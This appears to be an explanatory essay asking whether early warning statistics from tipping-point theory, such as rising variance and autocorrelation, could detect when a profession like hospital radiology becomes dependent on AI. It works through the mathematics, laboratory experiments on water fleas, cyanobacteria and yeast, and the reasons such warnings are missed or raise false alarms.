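# Can early warning indicators detect tipping points in human reliance on AI?

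## Tipping points, reliance on AI, and the case for a warning

Early warning indicators are statistics intended to show that a system is nearing an abrupt change that will be hard to undo. They are based on critical slowing down, a mathematical regularity in which some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach such a change. The slower recovery affects ordinary measurements, and ecologists and climate scientists have looked for signs of it in lakes, fish stocks and ocean currents. Human reliance on artificial intelligence is a newer candidate for this method. If a profession or an organisation can pass a point beyond which it no longer manages without AI, the same statistics might show that it is getting close. No published study appears to have computed them on data about reliance on AI, so the case for trying still rests on theory and on results from other fields.

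*Hospitals are a proving ground for what AI can do* (Chen and Deng, 2026) describes Samir Abboud, chief of emergency radiology at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, who could finish an X-ray report in as little as 75 seconds. In 2024 the health system introduced generative AI that analyses scans and drafts the reports. Abboud checks each draft in about 45 seconds.

In a hypothetical department of this kind some years later, managers have set staffing by the faster pace. The older radiologists have retired, and the younger ones have corrected thousands of drafts but written few reports from scratch. The vendor's system goes down for three days. By noon on the first day, scans are arriving faster than the staff can read them, and by evening some of the juniors admit that they are unsure what they would have written without a draft. Nobody foresaw this, because on ordinary days the reports went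 out on time and were mostly right.

The risk of an outage is less speculative than the loss of skill. *Infographic* (Wicklund, 2026) reports that ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, ranked "digital darkness", a sudden loss of access to electronic systems, second on its list of health technology hazards for 2026, behind the misuse of AI chatbots. DHInsights describes the danger as staff working under unfamiliar procedures in a hospital that has come to depend entirely on its electronic systems. A review for ultrasound staff, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, finds no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers. Its concern about deskilling is based on studies of people reading other kinds of scan and on general theory about automation.

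Average output in the department's records could not have shown, a year ahead, that the department was close to this state, because output with the AI running stayed high throughout. Early warning indicators might have shown it, since a system's capacity to recover may weaken while its average still looks healthy.

### Stable states and the thresholds between them

The usual picture is a ball in a valley, with a second valley on the far side of a hill. The ball's position represents the state of the system, and the shape of the land the outside conditions. If the ball is nudged, it rolls back. Lenton, Abrams and colleagues (2023), in *Key concepts*, attribute that return to damping feedback. A feedback is a loop of causes through which a change in a system shrinks or enlarges itself.

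They also give the everyday example of a person leaning back on a chair. If the person leans a little, the balance of forces brings the chair upright again, but if they lean too far, they fall to the floor. Being upright and being on the floor are alternative stable states, meaning that the system can persist in either under the same conditions. Between them is a balance point, where the slightest nudge can send the person either way.

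A hard enough push will send the ball over the hill, but the ball can also roll away because the landscape changes. As outside conditions shift, the valley grows shallower until it disappears and hardly any push is needed. A tipping point is a threshold past which a small further change makes a system move to a different state through its own feedbacks.

Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, measure the strength of a feedback loop by its gain, g. A disturbance of size Δx returns as g × Δx after going once around the loop. If g is 0.5, a disturbance of 1 returns as 0.5, then 0.25, and fades. If g is 1.1, it returns as 1.1, then 1.21, and keeps growing until something else limits it. A reinforcing loop is therefore not enough for tipping, since many such loops amplify a change somewhat and then settle.

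Restoring the old conditions may not bring the ball back, because the first valley can reappear while the ball sits in the second. This is called hysteresis. Fertiliser running into a clear lake can turn it murky, and clearing the water again typically means cutting nutrients far below the level at which it became murky. In the imagined hospital, hysteresis would mean that returning to an earlier year's staffing and software did not restore the department's ability to work unaided, perhaps because the people who could have taught the juniors had left.

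### Fast change without a tipping point

Outside mathematics, the phrase "tipping point" is used much more loosely. Morton Grodzins and Thomas Schelling used it in work on racial segregation in American neighbourhoods, and Malcolm Gladwell's 2000 bestseller popularised it. Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues (2018), in *Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems*, counted 23 distinct features in scholars' definitions. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, complain that the label now covers the collapse of an Atlantic current, the price of clean energy and food waste. They add that the word "point" implies a single threshold even where a system may have none. Timothy Lenton, the climate scientist whose work they criticise, told Grist that tipping points are real and well established in both climate and social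 systems.

Warnings call for the strict sense of "tipping point", because the warning statistics are derived from the mathematics of stable states. There is no particular reason to expect them to rise before other large changes that a journalist might call tipping points. Abrams and colleagues, including Lenton, require self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold, and persistence afterwards. Smartphone adoption doesn't meet their definition because it had no sharp threshold, although it reinforced itself and locked people in.

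The steep middle of an adoption curve can look like a tipping point even when it isn't one. In the simplest model of adoption, each user recruits others, so growth is slow at first, fastest when half the population has joined, and slow again near the end. Once the first users exist, the population can settle only at full adoption, and it moves towards that state throughout, including during the steep middle.

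If a hospital's radiologists go from using AI on a tenth of their reports to using it on nine tenths within 18 months, that alone isn't evidence of a tipping point, because the AI may simply have become good and cheap. Evidence of a tipping point would have to show either that the department could remain at both low and high AI use with the same tools, prices and staffing, or that the change remained after whatever drove it was reversed.

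### Delegation, deference, dependence and loss of skill

"Reliance" also covers several things that can change independently. Delegation is the share of tasks that a person or organisation hands to AI. Deference is accepting an AI's answer over one's own judgement. Dependence is reliance so heavy that the person or organisation can no longer do the task adequately without AI. Loss of skill is a decline in what people can do without AI, which researchers can measure as unaided performance.

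The literature often conflates these concepts. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction, defines over-reliance as excessive dependence, "i.e., delegation of tasks", at the expense of one's own capabilities, which combines three of the four in one sentence. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) more carefully distinguishes overreliance, a failure of judgement in a particular instance, such as accepting a wrong answer, from overdependence, a lasting pattern of substituting the machine for one's own thinking. Each can arise without the other, and either can lead to deskilling. *Deskilling dilemma*, on medical education, uses the term "never-skilling" for people who fail to develop the ability in the first place.

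Abboud's two figures show that a department can depend heavily on AI even if its radiologists have lost no skill. A radiologist who takes 75 seconds per report without AI finishes 48 an hour, while one who takes 45 seconds with AI finishes 80. Suppose a department has hired just enough people to keep up at the faster rate. When the AI fails, 40 percent of its reports go unwritten each hour, even if every radiologist is as good as ever. A monitor that tested only individual competence would miss this dependence.

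Deference is hard to see when the AI is right, because a person who agrees with it may have reached the same answer alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reports this objection to simply counting how often people follow correct and incorrect advice. Cases where the AI is wrong and the person started out right are more revealing. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, wrong advice misled people in 1.7 percent of the cases where they had been correct at first. They passed up correct help more often, in 3.9 percent of opportunities. When the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, the rate at which it misled people rose above 10 percent.

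People can also defer with their eyes open. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models someone who gains γ for a correct decision, loses β for a wrong one, and pays a cost in effort, written here as c, to work the problem out. If P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the human are right, the person does best to accept the AI's answer whenever

P_AI ≥ P_H − c / (γ + β).

With γ and β both at 1 and c at 0.2, a person who is right 90 percent of the time will accept the answer of an AI that is right only 80 percent of the time. The person has weighed the effort against the gain, and a change in pay or workload would alter the choice, so this is not a tipping point.

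Heavy reliance may also be the right policy. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) concludes from a formal model that an organisation should withhold a weak AI from its staff, combine a middling one with their judgement, and automate once the AI is strong enough. Philosophers similarly argue from track records that if an authority reliably outperforms you, mixing in your own reasons risks making you less accurate. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts much of this and argues that people should by default defer to an AI with a well-established advantage. He makes exceptions where the question lies outside the AI's validated domain, the AI shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the person has reasons the AI plausibly did not consider.

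People need some competence in the subject to spot most of those exceptions, and dependence can erode that competence even when the AI is excellent. How much this matters depends on the task. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the erosion of mental arithmetic by calculators is less worrying, because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and errors usually do little harm. Critical reasoning and clinical judgement are broader skills, and language models are not yet reliable across all of them.

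A shift into dependence is therefore not necessarily harmful. Lenton and colleagues make the same point about tipping points in general, and call the statistics "early opportunity indicators" when the coming change is welcome. An indicator can show at most that the present state is losing stability, and people still have to decide whether to defend that state.

### The argument for an indicator

The case for watching reliance on AI in this way needs six premises.

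1. Reliance has alternative stable states. With the same tools, prices and rules, a department could persist either with staff who can work unaided or in a condition where it cannot manage without AI.
2. Outside conditions push the department slowly towards the point at which the state of working competence disappears.
3. On the way there, some quantity that people can measure recovers more slowly from small disturbances.
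4. The records of that quantity are long, frequent and clean enough to show the slowing.
5. A rise in the indicator seldom occurs without a shift.
6. The warning leaves time to act.

The conclusion depends on all six premises, so it is less certain than any one of them. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be about 26 percent.

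The first premise has a plausible mechanism. *Is accuracy enough?*, on AI in clinical neurophysiology, describes an expected loop between dependency on AI support and deskilling, in which people who practise less get worse and then have more reason to rely on AI. But the loop has to be strong enough to create a second stable state. Some models have this feature, including the one in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), where human capability falls sharply once AI capability passes a threshold. However, a threshold in a model follows from the model's assumptions.

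The second premise also requires that the system be pushed slowly. A system can tip in other ways, because a chance shock can knock it out of a state that is still stable, or conditions can change faster than it can follow. Abrams and colleagues warn that neither route produces critical slowing down. A hospital that replaces its reporting software over a weekend, for example, makes an abrupt change that doesn't meet the premise.

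A tipping point with a slow cause may still leave little time to act. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) studied pairs of systems in which a slow one drives a faster one. When the fast system tips while the slow one is also tipping, the warning typically comes only on the timescale of the slow system's collapse, which can be far shorter than the build-up to that collapse.

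*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026), a study of honeybee colonies, separates three requirements that can be used to sort these premises. The first is dynamical plausibility, which is whether the system can undergo the kind of transition that the indicators should, in theory, precede. The premises about two stable states, a slow push and a slowing of the system's own recovery belong here. The second is detectability, which is whether the available measurements can reveal that slowing, given their frequency, their noise and how closely they track the thing of interest. For example, a department might be losing resilience in its staff's unaided judgement while recording only turnaround times.

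A signal has predictive utility if it gives specific and timely information about a coming transition. This covers false alarms and time to act, but Proverbio and colleagues also require that the information go beyond what ordinary changes in the system's state already provide, a condition the six premises leave out. If the department tested its radiologists without AI every month and their accuracy fell from 95 percent to 80, its chief would have reason to worry without any theory of tipping points. A subtler statistic, such as the correlation between each month's score and the last, would be worth computing only if it rose before accuracy fell, or if it distinguished departments heading for collapse from those about to level off.

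## Why systems recover more slowly near a tipping point

The premise that recovery slows as a system approaches a tipping point comes from mathematics. In the simplest case, one quantity, x, describes the state of the system, such as the number of fish in a lake, and an equation gives how fast x changes while outside conditions stay fixed. The rate of change is zero at a stable state, x*, negative just above x*, and positive just below x*, so x drifts back toward x* from either side.

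Up close, a smooth curve looks like a straight line. Mathematicians use this fact to linearise the equation, which means replacing the curve near x* with a line. If y is the small distance between x and x*, then y changes at a rate of −λy, where the positive number λ is the return rate. The disturbance decays as

y(t) = y(0) × exp(−λt).

After a time of 1/λ, about 37 percent of the disturbance is left. That takes two weeks if λ is 0.5 per week and ten weeks if λ is 0.1. *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals* (Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues, 2026) relates this to a ball in a valley. λ is the curvature of the valley at its lowest point, so the ball rolls back slowly when the valley is broad and shallow.

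van Nes and Scheffer (2007), in *Slow Recovery from Perturbations as a Generic Indicator*, explain in plain terms why λ has to reach zero. At the tipping point the old state is on the border between stable and unstable, so a small disturbance neither shrinks nor grows. Further back, the state is stable and λ is positive. If λ changes continuously between those two situations, it must pass through small values first, and recovery must be slow there.

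### What random shocks add

Most systems receive small shocks all the time rather than one isolated push, so the slower recovery has to show up in the resulting fluctuations.

Suppose that random shocks add σ² to the variance of y in each unit of time. Recovery meanwhile shrinks every deviation at the rate λ. Variance depends on the square of the deviations, so it shrinks at the rate 2λ. The two effects balance when 2λ times the variance equals σ², which gives

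variance = σ² / (2λ).

If λ halves, the variance doubles, because more of each old shock is still there when the next one arrives.

The same reasoning gives the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each measurement and the one before it. Over a sampling interval Δt, a fraction exp(−λΔt) of the present deviation survives. The rest of the next measurement consists of new shocks that have nothing to do with the present one. So

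lag-1 autocorrelation = exp(−λΔt),

which climbs towards 1 as λ falls to zero. The strength of the shocks, σ, does not appear in this formula. If the shocks simply get bigger, variance rises and autocorrelation stays where it was, which is a good reason to compute both.

The autocorrelation also depends heavily on the sampling interval. When the recovery rate λ is 1 per week, weekly measurements have an autocorrelation of 0.37. If λ halves, it rises to 0.61, a change that a decent record might reveal. With measurements every five weeks, the same halving raises the autocorrelation from 0.01 to 0.08, which an observer would probably miss.

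### How quickly the return rate falls

The simplest equation with a fold bifurcation is

dx/dt = d − x²,

where d is the distance left between present conditions and the tipping point. It has a stable state at √d and an unstable threshold at −√d. As d shrinks, the two move together, and at d = 0 they meet and disappear. The slope of the right-hand side at the stable state is −2√d, so λ = 2√d. Masuda (2026), in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points*, uses the same square-root law for folds in networks with many interacting parts.

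In a transcritical bifurcation, by contrast, the stable state changes without a jump. An example is dx/dt = x(d − x), a crude model of a population x whose growth rate d falls as its surroundings get worse. The stable population and the return rate λ both equal d, so as d falls to zero, the population shrinks smoothly to nothing and the return rate falls in proportion to the distance to the bifurcation.

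In both cases, λ starts at 1 and there is one measurement per unit of time. The table shows variance as a multiple of its starting value, and recovery time grows by the same multiple.

| Distance left | Fold: λ | Fold: autocorrelation | Fold: variance | Transcritical: λ | Transcritical: autocorrelation | Transcritical: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.37 | ×1 | 1.00 | 0.37 | ×1 |
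| 50% | 0.71 | 0.49 | ×1.4 | 0.50 | 0.61 | ×2 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.61 | ×2 | 0.25 | 0.78 | ×4 |
| 4% | 0.20 | 0.82 | ×5 | 0.04 | 0.96 | ×25 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.90 | ×10 | 0.01 | 0.99 | ×100 |

As a system approaches a fold, most of the signal comes late, and recovery time doubles only after the system has covered three quarters of the distance. The transcritical case produces a larger signal at every later stage but ends without a jump, so a strong signal does not show that the coming change will be abrupt. Van Nes and Scheffer add that recovery can slow even in a system that has no tipping point and is only becoming more sensitive to its conditions.

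In the fold equation, the stable state, √d, falls in proportion to λ, so the system's average also falls as it nears the fold. λ is the better warning sign because it always reaches zero at the fold, whereas nobody knows in advance what average a lake or a fish stock will have there.

In practice λ rarely gets that far. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) point out in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* that shocks will often push a system over before it reaches the fold, and that measurement noise keeps autocorrelation below 1. They simulated a harvested population at a low harvest rate and again just short of collapse. The correlation between successive states rose from 0.76 to 0.90, and the standard deviation rose from 0.016 to 0.091. Because autocorrelation was already 0.76 at the low harvest rate, a high value means little unless it is compared with earlier values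 from the same system.

The push must also be slower near a fold for the formulas to hold. Recovery time grows without limit as the system approaches the fold, so even a slow, steady drift eventually becomes too fast.

### The indicators

Recovery time, measured by disturbing the system and timing its return, is the most direct indicator. Scheffer and colleagues note that the disturbance can be very small, because only the behaviour close to the stable state matters, so the test need not endanger the system. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024) write in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* that the method needs a well-defined disturbance and a clear idea of when the system is back to normal, and that both may be missing outside a laboratory.

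Researchers usually use lag-1 autocorrelation and variance as substitutes for measuring recovery speed directly. They may report variance as a standard deviation or as the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. They can also calculate the return rate from autocorrelation, using λ = −ln(autocorrelation) / Δt.

Spectral reddening is another sign of slower recovery. Any fluctuating record can be broken down into slow and fast waves, and as recovery slows, the slow waves account for more of the total. The name refers to red light, which has a lower frequency than blue. One way to measure reddening is to divide the strength of the fluctuations at a low frequency, such as one cycle every 20 measurements, by their strength at a high frequency, such as one cycle every two.

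Skewness, the lopsidedness of a distribution, changes near a fold for a different reason. The unstable threshold approaches the stable state from one side, and the pull back toward the stable state is weaker on that side. The system stays there longer, so its measurements form a longer tail in that direction. Skewness can rise or fall, depending on whether the alternative state lies above or below the present one.

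Flickering happens when shocks are strong enough to push the system into the other state and back before it shifts for good. It raises variance at first. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, simulated a flickering system for 10,000 steps. Its standard deviation rose until about step 8,000 and then declined, because by then the system was spending most of its time in the collapsed state. Anyone watching only the standard deviation might have mistaken the decline for a recovery. Flickering is also a fairly late warning, since the system has already been in the other state several times.

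#### Patterns across space and networks

A snapshot of many similar units can sometimes replace a long record of one. As the patches of a forest lose stability, they should differ more from one another at any given moment. Clarke and colleagues found in a model that snapshots work well when the patches influence each other only weakly, even if conditions are changing fast. When the influence is strong, the patches change together, so a snapshot contains little more information than a single patch would, and the spatial warning disappears. Records over time then work better, provided that conditions change slowly.

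Early warning indicators are harder to interpret in networks whose units differ from one another. Masuda shows that the variance across a network has two parts, one from fluctuations and one from lasting differences between the units. The lasting differences can grow or shrink as conditions change, regardless of whether the system is losing stability. In his simulations, which included a model of the US power grid with 4,941 units, the same statistic on the same network could reverse direction when he changed which condition was deteriorating. Radiologists in a department also have lasting differences, because some are better than others. Subtracting each unit's earlier baseline makes variance a more reliable indicator. It helps much less with skewness or with Moran's I, a measure of how closely neighbours resemble each other, and neither consistently rises or falls near a tipping point.

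### Computing an indicator from a record

The 2012 guide by Dakos and colleagues applies the whole procedure to a simulated stock of vegetation under grazing. They raised the grazing rate steadily over 1,000 steps. The fold lies at a rate of about 2.604, and the vegetation collapsed at around step 970.

They first cut the record off at the collapse and made sure the measurements were complete and evenly spaced. Filling gaps by interpolation is risky, because values estimated from their neighbours will correlate with them. The guide also advises measuring at intervals shorter than the system's slowest recovery time. Many monitoring programmes instead space their measurements out to avoid autocorrelation.

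The next step is to remove the trend. The vegetation declined as grazing increased, so early values were high and late ones were low, which created correlation that had nothing to do with recovery. Dakos and colleagues drew a smooth curve through the data and kept each value's difference from the curve.

They then computed the autocorrelation within a window of 485 points, half the record, moved the window forward one point, and repeated this until the window reached the end of the record. This produced a new series showing how the autocorrelation changed over time.

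Kendall's tau measures the trend in that series. It is the number of pairs of values in which the later value is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. For the values 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, five pairs rise and one falls, so tau is 4/6, or 0.67. Tau is 1 for a series that always rises and −1 for one that always falls. It was 0.94 for the autocorrelation of the simulated vegetation.

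That number is weaker evidence than it looks. Neighbouring windows share 484 of their 485 points, so the indicator drifts smoothly even when stability is constant, and it can climb for a long time by chance. To check for this, Dakos and colleagues generated 1,000 surrogate series, artificial records with the same length and similar short-term correlations but no approaching collapse, and computed tau for each. The probability of so strong a rise by chance was at most 0.001 for autocorrelation, but 0.073 for standard deviation and 0.8 for skewness. So even with 970 evenly spaced measurements of a system that certainly had a fold, neither standard deviation, one of the two main indicators, nor skewness met the usual 5 percent cut-off.

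Tau also ignores the size of a change. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) cautions that tau may miss accelerating changes, and the square-root law predicts a late acceleration before a fold.

#### When the settings change the answer

The analyst chooses both the width of the window and the amount of smoothing. A short window gives a jumpy estimate because it contains few points, while a long one mixes healthy and unhealthy periods. If the smooth curve is too stiff, some of the trend stays in the data. If it is too flexible, it follows the fluctuations that the indicator should measure, and subtracting the curve removes them.

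Dakos and colleagues repeated their analysis with windows covering 25 to 75 percent of the record and a wide range of smoothing. Autocorrelation rose every time. Standard deviation mostly trended upward too, but it trended downward under some of the most flexible smoothing. An analyst using those settings would have concluded that the vegetation was getting more stable as it approached collapse.

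The guide recommends checking many settings this way and choosing among them based on the nature of the data, not on which gives the largest tau. For a working monitor, fixing the settings before the data arrive would be safer still. Dakos and colleagues knew when the simulated collapse came and ended the record there. Someone watching a live system would not know this and would have to decide each month whether the latest rise is large enough to act on.

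### From catastrophe theory to a general method

The idea grew out of catastrophe theory, which describes how small changes in conditions can cause sudden jumps. The mathematician René Thom developed the theory in the 1960s and 1970s, and Christopher Zeeman popularised it. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recount that it drew severe criticism and fell out of use, and that later attempts to apply it widely failed to match its variables to anything in the world. Researchers still kept looking for warning signs, and Kefi (2013) notes that Gilmore was already writing of "catastrophe flags" in 1981.

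Van Nes and Scheffer credit the ecologist Christian Wissel with proving in 1984 that recovery slows to zero near such thresholds in continuous models. Wissel wanted to locate a threshold by measuring the lengthening recovery times at a safe distance from it and extrapolating. Preliminary harvesting experiments on rotifers, microscopic aquatic animals, agreed well with his theory.

Researchers developed much of the statistical toolkit in the 2000s. Held and Kleinen showed in 2004 that autocorrelation rises before a shift in an ocean circulation model, and Carpenter and Brock showed in 2006 that variance rises before a shift in a lake model. Van Nes and Scheffer then studied recovery rates in six ecological models, three with fold bifurcations and three with transcritical ones.

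Scheffer and colleagues brought this work together in a 2009 review and argued that it applied far beyond ecology. The indicators were appealing because people could use them without understanding the mechanism. The same statistics should rise in a lake and a brain if the stable state of each is weakening, even if the two have nothing else in common. Controlled experiments on lasers and squid nerve fibres had already shown the slowing itself.

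The review also argued in reverse, suggesting that similar signals in such different systems may mean that their sudden shifts are related to bifurcations. This inference is weaker because, as the review notes, the same signals can occur before smooth changes, and can arise by chance or from trends in the shocks. The review also said that the moment of a shift would remain hard to predict.

### Water fleas, cyanobacteria and yeast

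Drake and Griffen (2010), in *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*, tested the indicators on laboratory populations of water fleas, some in worsening conditions and others in constant ones. Four indicators showed the transition as early as 110 days ahead, about eight water-flea generations, and the populations in constant conditions did not show the same patterns. Without these controls, the signals were harder to interpret because the populations had not yet stabilized when the deterioration began. Combining indicators into composite indices improved the prediction.

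*Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (Dai, Vorselen and colleagues, 2012) states that these populations probably declined through a transcritical bifurcation. If so, the experiment confirms that the indicators can appear before extinction, but it does not test them on an abrupt collapse with a second stable state.

In *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012) grew cyanobacteria, microbes that live by photosynthesis, under light strong enough to harm them. A dense culture shades its own cells but a thin one cannot, so above a critical light level the population collapses. The researchers disturbed the cultures slightly at different light levels. As the light approached the critical level, recovery slowed over a large range of conditions, and autocorrelation in the ordinary fluctuations rose.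 They concluded that chance made the timing of a collapse unpredictable, but that the indicators might rank systems from resilient to fragile. A follow-up experiment, *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population*, found hysteresis in light-stressed cyanobacteria, as expected of a system with two stable states.

Dai and colleagues objected that neither experiment had located its tipping point directly, and set out to do so with baker's yeast. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside their walls, so each cell feeds partly on sugar that its neighbours have broken down. Growth per cell is about 40 percent faster at intermediate densities than at low ones, and a population whose density falls too low cannot sustain itself.

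Each day the researchers moved a small fraction of every population into fresh food and discarded the rest. A dilution factor of 750 meant that one part in 750 survived, so raising the factor raised the death rate. They started populations at many densities under eight dilution factors and found the stable density and the critical density below which a population died out. Every population survived at a factor of 250. At factors between 500 and 1,600, survival depended on the starting density, and above 1,600 every population collapsed.

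They also gave some stable populations a one-day dose of salt. Those at low dilution factors recovered, while those at higher ones went extinct.

To measure the indicators, the team followed at least 46 replicate populations for five days at each dilution factor. As the factor approached the fold, the standard deviation of density more than doubled and the coefficient of variation rose more than fourfold. Both began to climb at a factor of around 1,000. The autocorrelation time, which measures how long fluctuations persist, rose from less than two days to more than a week, and direct estimates of recovery time also increased. Skewness showed no systematic change. Simulations of the same system predicted that it would shrink slightly, because the valley became flatter on both sides.

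The experiment by Dai and colleagues is the best laboratory evidence that critical slowing down occurs before a real fold, but its conditions are hard to reproduce elsewhere. They held each population at a fixed dilution factor and compared dozens of copies, so they never had to extract a trend from a single drifting record. The stable density also fell as the fold approached, which is partly why the coefficient of variation rose more than the standard deviation. Because of this fall, cell counts alone would also have given some warning.

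Even here, the exact position of the tipping point is uncertain. A later experiment, *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, found that yeast was stable at a dilution factor of 1,400 and went extinct at 1,600, and used a fitted model to estimate the tipping point at about 1,505. Close to the tipping point, noise grows relative to the signal, and researchers need to observe each population for longer to tell whether it is stable.

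## Missed shifts and false alarms

Dai and colleagues pushed their yeast towards a fold whose position they had mapped. Outside a laboratory, an observer seldom knows whether a fold exists. Some systems collapse without slowing down first, while others slow down, or seem to, and never collapse.

### Shifts without a signal

In noise-induced tipping, random shocks push a system over the threshold while its old state is still stable. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes give the typical wait before this happens as proportional to exp(ΔV/σ²), where ΔV is the depth of the potential well that holds the system in its old state and σ is the strength of the shocks. If ΔV/σ² is 10 and the shocks become 20% stronger, the typical wait becomes about 21 times shorter. Recovery time and autocorrelation stay the same despite the higher risk, because the system's return rate hasn't changed.

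Dakos and colleagues note that when the state is also weakening, the indicators may still show the danger growing, even if a shock tips the system before it reaches the fold. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, describe such monitoring as a "race against the clock". An observer needs a long record to measure slower recovery, but the closer the system is to the fold, the sooner a shock is likely to tip it and end the record.

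Rate-induced tipping happens when conditions change faster than the system can follow. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, work through a case in which changing conditions move a stable state along at a steady speed, r, with an unstable threshold always the same distance away. Let y be the system's position, measured from the midpoint between the two. With the distances set to convenient values,

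dy/dt = y² − 1 + r.

When conditions aren't changing, r is 0, the stable state is at −1, the threshold is at 1, and the return rate is 2. The same is true if conditions stop changing at any later moment, so the stable state never weakens. While conditions are changing, the system lags behind its stable state, settling at −0.71 when r is 0.5 and at −0.5 when r is 0.75. Once r exceeds 1, the system can't keep up and crosses the threshold.

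Reviewers disagree about whether such a shift gives any warning. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes state that it produces no slowing, while Dakos and colleagues write that it could. The equation shows how both can happen. Small disturbances to the trailing system decay at the rate 2√(1 − r), where r is the speed of change. Recovery therefore slows if r rises gradually towards 1, just as it does near an ordinary fold, but if r jumps from 0.2 to 1.2, there is no gradual slowing to detect.

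A single large shock can also cause a shift, as when one heatwave bleaches a coral reef. In a radiology department, half the senior readers might resign in one month. The data from before the shock may look normal. Dakos and colleagues add that when one system's collapse brings down another, the second system may experience it as this kind of shock, which nobody could have foreseen by watching the second system alone.

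Even a system pushed slowly towards collapse may not recover more slowly from disturbances. The usual derivation of slower recovery assumes a smooth landscape. Hastings and Wysham (2010) argued that many ecological systems lack one because of how their nonlinear dynamics combine with environmental variability, and so will not show the typical indicators. They illustrated the argument with several ecological models under slowly changing conditions.

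In other models the indicators move in the opposite direction. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe work by Titus and Watson in which worsening conditions make the valley narrower and steeper. The population recovers faster as it approaches collapse, and variance and autocorrelation both fall. An observer looking only for rising values would conclude that the population was getting safer.

### Measuring the wrong variable

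A system with many variables may slow down in only one of them, or in one combination of them. An observer who measures something else can miss the slowing.

Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, modelled a predator that eats only the adults of its prey. They raised the predator's death rate gradually until its population collapsed at a fold. Neither the predator numbers nor the adult prey numbers gave any warning. Fluctuations grew only among the juvenile prey, and only when random disturbances hit the juveniles directly or each of the three groups independently. When the disturbances hit only the adults, or all three groups in the same way, no group gave a warning, and autocorrelation fell in all of them.

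More data would hardly have helped, since each estimate already used 50,000 time units. The slowing did occur, but almost entirely in the number of juveniles, and other disturbances died away quickly. Boerlijst and colleagues note that marine fish monitoring often covers only older fish.

In a milder form of the problem, the measured quantity is a mixture of a variable that is slowing and one that is not. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show that, near a fold,

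measured variance = a/√d + b,

where d is the distance left to the fold. The first term comes from the slowing variable and the second from the stable one. The first term grows without limit as d shrinks, so a signal does appear eventually, but b can hide it for most of the way.

The table compares the slowing variable with the mixture, assuming that the stable variable accounts for nine tenths of the variance at the start. The last column gives the distance an observer would calculate if they mistook the mixture for the slowing variable.

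| True distance left | Variance of slowing variable | Variance of mixture | Distance the observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | ×1 | ×1 | 100% |
| 25% | ×2 | ×1.1 | 83% |
| 4% | ×5 | ×1.4 | 51% |
| 1% | ×10 | ×1.9 | 28% |

If the observer raises an alarm when variance is 50 percent above its starting level, the alarm comes with 44 percent of the distance left for the slowing variable but less than 3 percent left for the mixture. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that the lack of a clear signal is not evidence that a system is far from a transition.

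A count of errors in a radiology department's finished reports is probably a mixture of this kind, because it depends on both the software's accuracy and the readers' vigilance. If the software consistently catches most errors, the count could look stable while the readers' own checking becomes less resilient.

When a system has many units, choosing carefully which ones to watch may help. Kato and Masuda (2026), in *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*, simulated networks of oscillators that begin to move in step as the links between them strengthen. In a network of 100 oscillators, two of their three indicators performed nearly as well with four well-chosen oscillators as with all 100. The third, the variance of how closely the chosen oscillators moved together, was substantially weaker. The best method of choosing the four also required observing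 every oscillator first.

### Signals without a shift

Stronger shocks raise variance even when recovery has not slowed, and a 41 percent increase in their strength is enough to double it. Treating that rise as a sign of an approaching fold would be a false alarm. The danger may still have grown, however, because stronger shocks also make noise-induced tipping more likely if a second stable state exists.

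Autocorrelation is unaffected by the size of the shocks but not by how long each one lasts. The standard formulas assume that every shock is independent of the one before. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also work out the case in which the shocks themselves fade gradually, at a rate β. For a system with return rate λ, the correlation between measurements one time unit apart is then

(λe^(−β) − βe^(−λ)) / (λ − β).

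With λ fixed at 1, independent shocks give an autocorrelation of 0.37. Shocks that fade at a rate of 2 raise it to 0.60, and shocks that fade at a rate of 0.5 raise it to 0.85. A department might see such a rise if its staff shortages began to last for months instead of days, even if its staff still recovered from each disruption as quickly as before.

One check is to compute the same indicators on whatever is disturbing the system. If the indicators rise for staff absences as they do for reporting errors, the absences may explain the rise for errors. Dakos and colleagues warn that this works only if the disturbances are independent of the system. For instance, absences might increase because the department is already struggling, in which case they are not an outside cause.

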